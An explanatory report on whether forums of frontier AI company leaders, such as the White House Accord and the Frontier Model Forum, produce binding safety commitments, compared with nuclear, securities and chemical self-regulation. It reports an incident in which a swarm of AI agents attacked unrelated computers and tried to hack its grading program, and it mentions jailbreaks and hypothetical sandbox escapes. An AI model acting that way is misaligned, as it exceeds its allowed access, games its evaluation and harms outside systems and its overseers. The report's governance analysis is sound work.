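# Standing Forums of Frontier AI Company Leaders: Can They Produce Binding Safety Commitments?

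## What these forums are, and when a commitment binds

Since 2023 the leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have met repeatedly, with each other and with governments, to agree on safety measures. These forums range from short summits to permanent associations with their own staff, and most have produced promises. As of early December 2026, it was still unsettled whether those promises can make a company do something it would rather not do.

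Two new cases arose that week. On 3 December six companies met US officials and set dates for carrying out pledges they had made at the White House in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Those pledges make up the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out. On 4 December AI leaders launched ten principles at Buckingham Palace, which do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, according to the launch statement in IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Neither text carried a penalty. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), but the meaning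 of that phrase is not obvious.

### Who meets, and why

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The four biggest in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta also trains large models. Those five signed the Accord together with Nvidia, which is included mainly because it sells the chips the others use for training. Microsoft's chief executive came to the White House that day but did not sign, and no Chinese company signed either. The companies at these meetings therefore only partly overlap with those able to build dangerous systems.

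The leaders share a risk, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, described in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Some months earlier, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei reported similar but milder incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

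A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the rest. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains that the industry's proposals therefore depend on collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. The New Indian Express' opinion column *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes one version of the problem, in which both sides would prefer to pause but each fears being the only one that does.

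The third motive is outside pressure, and it complicates the other two. Berkowitz, in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), described unpopular data centres, public alarm about doom scenarios and legislators who had noticed, 51 days before an election, that cracking down could help them politically. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A company with that motive needs to be seen agreeing, and a vague agreement may serve it as well as a strict one. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reported that one person who had worked with an existing industry body thought companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

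### Four kinds of forum

A standing forum is a body or series of meetings through which leaders of the same companies, or their delegates, expect to meet again. The expectation matters because a company that breaks its word has to face the others at the next meeting. A single dinner creates no such expectation. There are four common kinds of forum.

A permanent industry body has members, staff and rules, and it keeps working between meetings. The main example in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023. A body like this can build technical knowledge that no summit could. But its authority comes from its members, who also fund it.

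At a summit, a government invites the companies and chooses the subject. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 28 nations signed its declaration. The UK government reported that participants thought no single summit could resolve the challenges of frontier AI, and the summit led to follow-up meetings in South Korea and France. Binding regulation was never a goal, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

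Summits have trouble with continuity because each host starts from its own concerns. By the time the series reached New Delhi in February 2026, the declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", as MeriTalk reported. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, is a starker example. In May 2026 it updated the framework for reporting on AI practices under its Hiroshima AI Process. In June its leaders held a working lunch with AI executives at Évian, in France, but their final texts did not mention the process, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues observed in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). King Charles's meetings are closest to this type, although their host, unusually, has no power to regulate.

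Rivals can also meet without a host. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have a private working group preparing an organisation they plan to create, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The three companies first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026) reported that by late September they were going ahead without it and hoped to launch SAFA by early 2027. Their model is the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). A small group can settle details quickly, but everyone outside it has to take the result on trust. If SAFA launches, it will become a permanent industry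 body and will have to settle questions about membership that a working group can put off.

The last kind is a government task force that calls the companies in. Trump announced one, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports directly to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It must produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its job is to coordinate, and its announced duties include no power to punish anyone. But one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, so a company may reasonably feel some pressure when the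 task force invites it to a meeting.

Real arrangements mix these types. The Accord's signatories agreed to hold regular meetings, and they also answer the task force's invitations. A standing forum with the right people in it does not necessarily deal with safety. The AI for Good Global Commission, which a United Nations agency helped to launch in July 2026, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

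### Binding, procedural, substantive

A commitment is binding when someone other than the promiser can detect a breach and penalise it. Suppose a developer called Larch signs a contract with a group of hospitals. The contract lets the hospitals' engineers read Larch's log of safety incidents at any time, and Larch owes the hospitals $1 million for every incident it reports more than 72 hours late. The commitment is binding once Larch signs, even though no statute requires it and Larch was free to refuse.

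People tend to overlook the part of the definition that concerns detection. In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. The New Indian Express draws a parallel with AI, saying that a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A limit on that kind of training could not be enforced without people inside who could detect violations, whatever fines came with it.

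Amodei's essay contains an answer to that difficulty. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work in the company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The evaluators could detect and report a breach, but they could not penalize it by fining the company or stopping a release.

The word "penalty" is better kept for a consequence that an identifiable party has the power to impose, such as a court's damages, a regulator's fine, an insurer's refusal to pay, or expulsion from a body whose membership is worth having. By that standard, the Accord does not bind. Bad publicity hurts, and it may well have been what Trump meant by "morally binding", but nobody has the job of imposing it, and a company can decide that an early launch is worth a week of bad headlines.

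Government involvement does not determine whether a commitment binds. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a developer who declines has breached nothing. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), has separate sections on principles for legislation and on what Anthropic was doing voluntarily.

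The other distinction is between procedural and substantive commitments. A procedural commitment is a promise to set up a process, whatever the process then finds. Suppose Larch promises to hire an outside auditor by 1 March. If it signs one on 27 February, it has kept its promise, even if the auditor reports in April that half the safeguards do not work. A substantive commitment is a promise about the systems themselves, such as a promise to release no model that breaks out of its test environment more than once in a thousand trials. If Larch makes that promise and its new model breaks out five times in a thousand trials, it can keep the promise only by holding the model back.

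Whether a commitment is procedural or substantive does not determine whether it is binding. A company listed on a US stock exchange must have an outside firm audit its accounts. That duty is legally binding, but it is procedural because the law requires an audit, not a particular financial result. The European Union's transparency rules for AI, in force since 2 August 2026, are also legal duties, and they mostly concern disclosure. By contrast, 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. That commitment was substantive, but the text gave outsiders no way to enforce it.

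The remaining two combinations are binding substantive rules and voluntary procedural ones. A regulator enforces the rule that an airliner may not carry passengers if it fails its certification tests, while the Accord's promise to work with an external auditor is voluntary and concerns only procedure.

A commitment's wording can make it unclear which kind of promise a company has made. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's commitment that each company will put in place internal controls to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This could mean that a company only has to have the controls, or that it breaks its promise the first time one of its models hacks something. The Accord does not appoint anyone to decide which reading is correct.

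Procedure is still useful. An auditor may find a fault that nobody in the company knew about, and a promise to hold back a failing model means little until someone has built the test. But a company that promises only to follow a procedure can keep its promise and still release a dangerous system.

### Five questions for every forum

The same five questions make it possible to compare a king's reception with a trade association.

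- Who sits in the forum? Seniority matters here as well as the list of companies. OpenAI's signature on the Accord came from its president, Greg Brockman, and at the December meeting the companies sent "representatives". Absences count too: the planners of SAFA did not expect its first round of evaluations to cover Meta or most developers of open-source models, according to 李.
- How often does it meet? A fixed calendar gives the members a day on which to ask about last time's promises. An agreement to meet "regularly" does not.
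- What exactly did the companies promise? The verb deserves attention ("will", "will aim to"), and so does the object, which may be a model or only a policy about models.
- Who checks? It could be the company, an auditor the company pays, its competitors or a public agency. The Accord provides for an external auditor but establishes no common one and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six companies could pass six different examinations.
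- What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, expulsion, an awkward meeting or nothing.

Whether a promise binds depends on the answers to the last two questions. The first three are about how much a binding promise would matter, because even a strictly enforced one would protect nobody if it only required publishing a newsletter.

### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
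- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- 21–22 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- February 2026: India hosts the next summit in the series, in New Delhi.
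- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order on voluntary government access to models before release.
- 15–17 June 2026: AI executives join G7 leaders at Évian.
- 12 September 2026: The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorse slower development.
- Mid-September 2026: King Charles gathers about 60 people from the technology sector at Dumfries House in Scotland, by the count in 24 часа's *Крал Чарлз III приветства приемането на 10 принципа*.
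- 15 September 2026: OpenAI confirms that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the Accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the six signatories set dates for parts of the Accord.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace.

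## Three older industry bodies: nuclear operators, securities brokers, chemical makers

Competing companies in three American industries, nuclear power, securities brokerage and chemical manufacturing, were trying to police one another long before AI developers took up the idea. These attempts are useful comparisons because each has lasted for decades. They had very different backstops, meaning the regulator, court, insurer or law that acts when a company breaks the industry's own rules.

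### Nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects its own members. Every company licensed to build or operate a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO now has 22 members, according to its own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in May 2026. The members' chief executives sit on INPO's board, and their companies' dues supply most of its budget of about $110 million.

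The classic study is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees described appalling safety practices before the accident and presented INPO as a major cause of the change that followed. The title hints at why the companies cooperated. Another meltdown at the worst-run plant in the country could have closed the best-run one too, so each company depended on how the others behaved.

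INPO writes standards with its members' help, and these often go further than federal rules. After a serious problem at a plant, INPO may issue a report with recommendations for all members, who must act on them if the report is at one of the two most serious levels. Plants also send INPO operating data every month, and its staff search the data for early signs of decline.

A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review involves roughly 18 to 25 specialists, and a smaller team comes halfway between full reviews. They examine areas including maintenance, chemistry, training and fire protection, and they watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. Many of the reviewers work for other power companies, and an engineer who maintains the same kind of pump at another plant is hard to fool. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

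After an evaluation, INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, and the team reports to the company's chief executive. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) described a meeting on plant evaluations that all the chief executives had to attend. Those with poorly performing plants explained to the rest what had gone wrong and what they planned to do. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, took INPO more seriously than any other organisation he dealt with. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," he said.

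If a company ignores its peers, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then if necessary to its board of directors, and INPO may finally suspend the company's membership. Financial pressure starts well before that. INPO passes its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the power companies' collective insurer, and the results affect what members pay for cover, which may matter even to an executive unmoved by peer criticism. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners also share the bill when an accident at one plant costs more than its own liability insurance covers.

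INPO is backed by the NRC, which licenses reactors and can shut them down. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it alerts the company so that the company can report the breach. If the company doesn't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. By 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the best-known study of the chemical industry's programme, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. In one of those cases, the NRC went on to order a shutdown.

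People disagree about how much the regulator matters. The 2010 article attributed INPO's success to the executives' involvement and a harsh but private peer review, and expressly not to federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox, citing a later paper by Rees, gave weight to the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The two accounts are compatible, because if a chief executive knows that INPO can call the NRC, INPO will rarely have to, and anyone sitting in the meeting will see only colleagues talking frankly. When a White House commission considered an INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

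Performance did improve. American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after the accident, and the median plant now scores above 93% on a similar measure. It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused. In an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gave most of the credit to the power companies' own teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry on policy, spread the credit among the companies, INPO and a strong independent regulator in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). The companies also had their own reason to take INPO's advice, since a plant that runs for more hours sells more electricity.

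The obvious objection to INPO is its secrecy. Members must not pass its reports outside their own organisations, and they try to keep them out of lawsuits, so a family living next to a reactor cannot find out whether it scored 1 or 5. INPO argues that plant staff speak openly only when they trust that the information will stay private. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued the NRC for INPO reports that the agency held. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold documents that INPO had supplied voluntarily and in confidence.

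Secrecy would matter less if the public could rely on the regulator to check the same plants. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, doubted that the public could. Its *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still outstanding across at least 62 plants. Some were for problems that the NRC had listed as resolved as early as 1978.

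### Securities brokers

Self-regulation in the securities business relies far more on law. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and to discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to model SAFA on FINRA.

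FINRA is a private corporation and receives no government funding. But Congress requires securities traders to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Expulsion therefore effectively shuts a firm out of the American securities markets, as Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) explains. Suspension from INPO is much weaker on its own, because the power company would still hold its federal licence.

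Member firms help write FINRA's rules but cannot finalize them on their own. FINRA consults them on proposals, and they have seats on its board alongside representatives of the public. FINRA must then file a new rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. A federal judge noted that many of FINRA's actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

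FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). During 2025 it carried out 970 examinations of firms selected by risk and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern. If it finds misconduct, it can order compensation for customers, impose a fine, suspend or bar an individual, or suspend or expel a firm. People from other member firms may help judge the case.

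FINRA imposed $77.6 million in fines in 2025 and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. It barred 187 people and suspended 235, but it suspended only four firms and expelled one. It also barred far more people than it expelled firms between 2020 and 2024, with 1,102 bars and 19 expulsions, according to the yearly counts in FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

The figures are mixed on whether this amounts to strict policing. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than the year before, but its total for fines, restitution and disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains) rose by 77%, to $154 million. FINRA also approved $150 million in rebates to its member firms for 2025, nearly twice what it imposed in fines. It does not need the fines to pay its staff. In its latest budget summary, FINRA (2026) wrote that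 it sets no target for fines and could meet its goals without imposing any.

Even with these powers, a firm can hold out for years. FINRA filed a complaint in 2019 against Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City. In March 2022 a hearing panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged them unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to stop and to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. FINRA later determined that Alpine had violated the order to stop, committing more than 35,000 violations and taking over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In April 2023 it tried to expel the firm through an expedited procedure, but Alpine had already sued FINRA. In November 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA could not expel a firm this way unless the SEC reviewed the decision first, and FINRA changed its rules to match. AltsWire reported that a district judge later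 dismissed Alpine's whole challenge.

Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* sets out the dilemma that Alpine's lawyers posed. Either FINRA is a private body to which Congress has given too much public power, or it is part of the government and bound by the Constitution's rules for government bodies. Alpine argued that those rules would require the president to appoint FINRA's officers. The district judge held that FINRA is private and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA’s Enforcement Powers* mentions a proposal by some in Congress to abolish FINRA and give its powers to the SEC. Executives at small brokers have complained for years that FINRA goes after firms without the money or influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire as actions against* (2026).

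### Chemical makers

Critics complained that the chemical industry's programme had too little power. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Companies signed up to ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

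Those promises were procedural. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing waste reductions but didn't specify an amount, and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in principle revoke a company's membership, but it had never done so over Responsible Care when King and Lenox wrote, partly because competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another.

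King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure, new values and shared know-how led members of such a programme to clean up even without penalties, or whether dirty firms joined for the good name and then did little. The test was possible only because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, whether or not they belong to an industry programme. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants.

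Because some chemicals are more harmful than others, King and Lenox divided the weight of each chemical a plant released by the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency reporting under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released ten pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They then predicted each plant's score from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. They used the standardised gap between the actual and predicted scores to measure how dirty the plant was for its size and branch. A firm's figure was the average for its plants, weighted by size.

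Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and so were firms that polluted heavily for their size and sector. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 a year on a scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against strong claims that membership did harm, but were more confident that it had not made members improve faster than non-members.

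They also compared each firm's total emissions before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The gap remained significant when each firm was compared with itself over time. They suggested, as one explanation, that Responsible Care helped mainly by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

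There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so the members were improving too. They may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. And the statistical models accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how fast firms improved.

Another difficulty is that firms choose whether to join, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that no database records. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with a panel of 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect its plants' pollution. Their result was still unfavourable to the programme. Vidovic,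 Khanna and Delgado (2013) listed it with King and Lenox's among findings that voluntary programmes can be counterproductive, though they noted that other researchers have found such programmes quite effective.

By then the industry had changed the rules. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman answered Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 every participant also had to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The research seems to have helped. King's work with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise, according to a federal government report he cited in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

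A company in the programme can no longer rely only on self-assessment, but the outside auditor certifies its management system, not its emissions. Both pollution studies end before 2005, so neither can show whether certification changed emissions.

### What went with real constraint

| | INPO | FINRA | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | In theory, but no operator does | No | Yes |
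| Who checks? | INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies | FINRA's examiners | The company itself |
| What can a bad result cost? | Questioning by peers, dearer insurance, suspension | Fines, suspension, loss of the business | Membership, in theory |
| Who is the backstop? | The NRC and the insurer | The SEC and the courts | Nobody with a duty to enforce the codes |
| Can the public see the results? | No | Formal penalties, yes | Not the self-assessments |

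All three bodies had a detailed written code, funding from their members and senior executives who took part, so the table leaves these features out. The chemical association also held thousands of meetings and other forums a year. None of this can explain why INPO and FINRA had real power over their members while Responsible Care apparently had very little.

INPO and FINRA both used inspectors who did not work for the company they inspected, and both could make a bad result expensive. King and Lenox similarly argued from the chemical case that effective self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". A campaign group is an outsider but may be unable to judge a reactor's maintenance, while a trade association is well informed but depends on money from the companies it would have to punish. INPO also depends on its members' money, so the insurer and the NRC matter more to it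 than its own power of suspension.

Publicity separates the cases less clearly. INPO hides its scores from the public but still has influence, because the few people who see them (rival executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator) have reasons to act on them. Researchers could discover the slow progress of Responsible Care's members only because a separate law had made every large plant publish its emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

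Three hand-picked cases cannot prove that any of these features made companies behave better. Every American reactor operator belongs to INPO and every broker in the public market is subject to FINRA, so nobody can compare their members with similar companies outside. Only the chemical makers' body, the weakest of the three, left enough firms outside it for a test. The industries also differ in other ways. King and Lenox noted that INPO had far fewer companies to deal with and that government regulation had reduced competition between them. Causation may even run partly the other way, since companies that already expect to profit from safer plants have less to lose by letting an inspector in.

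## The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a permanent industry body, on 26 July 2023, five days after making their safety pledges at the White House. In a joint announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, they said it would use their technical expertise to improve safety tests and build a public library of solutions. They also wanted it to support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*.

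The Forum has since narrowed its focus to severe dangers, mainly AI that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out advanced cyberattacks. It identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps companies exchange information.

### Who belongs

Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members in his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Four of them later signed the Accord. The other two signatories, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, were not on the list, and neither was any Chinese developer.

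A company needs a frontier model to join the Frontier Model Forum, which defines the term broadly so that more companies can contribute. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, a general-purpose model counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 could therefore qualify by outperforming every model already in wide use by December 2025, even if several newer ones were better.

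The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the other conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for dealing with them, and support outside evaluations and research. It must promise to take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its work for at least three years. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release.

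That last condition is the closest the Forum comes to limiting releases, though it falls short of a limit. An applicant must have a process that could stop a model's release, but the applicant doesn't have to have ever stopped one, and the Forum specifies no test result that would require it to.

### Who runs it, and who pays

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the section that covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such groups may lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it. It does answer official requests for comment, and its *Publications* list includes five such responses between September 2024 and March 2026. Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, leads the staff. An operating board of the members' representatives oversees him.

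The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names six board members, one from each company. They were Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and a director from Amazon's cloud-computing business. All were senior, but none was a chief executive. At INPO, the nuclear operators' body, the chief executives sit on the board. A head of policy can take a complaint back to the company, but probably can't promise that it will postpone a product.

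Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which averages $500,000 per member. INPO's budget is more than 35 times as large. The Forum can afford a small staff, meetings and research papers, but not teams of inspectors inside six of the world's biggest AI developers.

The Forum's governance and membership pages contain no voting rule, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a majority of the board can overrule a reluctant company or whether each company has a veto. The pages also contain no procedure for disciplining or expelling a member. Private bylaws may cover both, but penalties the public doesn't know about would do little to reassure it.

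The founders did plan to bring in outsiders. In their 2023 announcement, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces as *Our purpose*, they promised an advisory board with members from a range of backgrounds. That October, Reuters (2023) reported that the Forum would create the board "in the coming months". The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still included the promise in September 2024 but no longer did by September 2026. The annual report lists no advisory board either.

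### What members tell each other

The Forum's members began sharing information before they had a formal agreement to do so. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what else the companies could exchange, and on what legal terms. In March 2025, the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that every member had signed the resulting agreement.

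The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt the model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and a warning might include who is behind the attempt and how they work. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

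Members may share this information only with one another, and recipients may use it only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting attacks and planning for incidents. The Forum built its own legal and technical channel for the exchange to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

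Suppose that Larch, the invented developer, belonged to the Forum and found that a series of harmless-looking questions got its model to explain how to make a toxin. Larch could send the questions to the other five or six companies. Those companies could try the questions on their own models, add them to a safety test or build a filter against them, but they couldn't use them to make a more popular chatbot. Sharing is voluntary, though, so Larch could keep quiet. If it did send a warning, the terms wouldn't require the other companies to fix their models.

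The same goes for actual accidents. OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to its task, and that autonomy would seem to fit the third category. Signing the agreement gave OpenAI a channel for telling its rivals about the attack, but did not require it to do so.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, describes the first year of the information-sharing agreement. Members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" requests in biology and computer security, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The Forum wrote that the exchanges had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and in May it went further and credited the exchanges with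 concrete improvements. It gave no example of a repaired flaw and did not say how many warnings members had sent.

Some of that secrecy is unavoidable, because a published jailbreak helps attackers until every company has fixed it. A yearly count of warnings sent and fixes made would reveal much less. Without even that count, outsiders cannot check the Forum's claim that the channel works.

The Forum also still shares information with only a small group. Its founders wanted it to share with governments as well as companies, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to do that. It planned a trial of sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. Excluding them matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and an attacker can target a company that hasn't been warned.

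OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The technique, adversarial distillation, involves training a new model on a stronger model's answers without permission. Meserole told Congress that it is a safety problem too, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards. That seems right, but companies also have an obvious commercial motive to report copying. It is much less clear how readily Forum members report something embarrassing about their own models.

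### Grants, reports and a rating scale

In October 2023 the Forum also announced a research fund, the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million from its four founders and several philanthropic backers, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund later grew to $12 million. Its first round, which opened in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second in November 2025 gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over.

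Some of the grants produced tests that anyone checking a model could use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, on practical problems in virus research. A model that answers them well might be able to help an attacker who is stuck in the laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons.

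Between April 2025 and February 2026, the Forum published five technical reports on safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. The reports cover capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and cyber risks. By the time the last report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), was published, every member had published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk.

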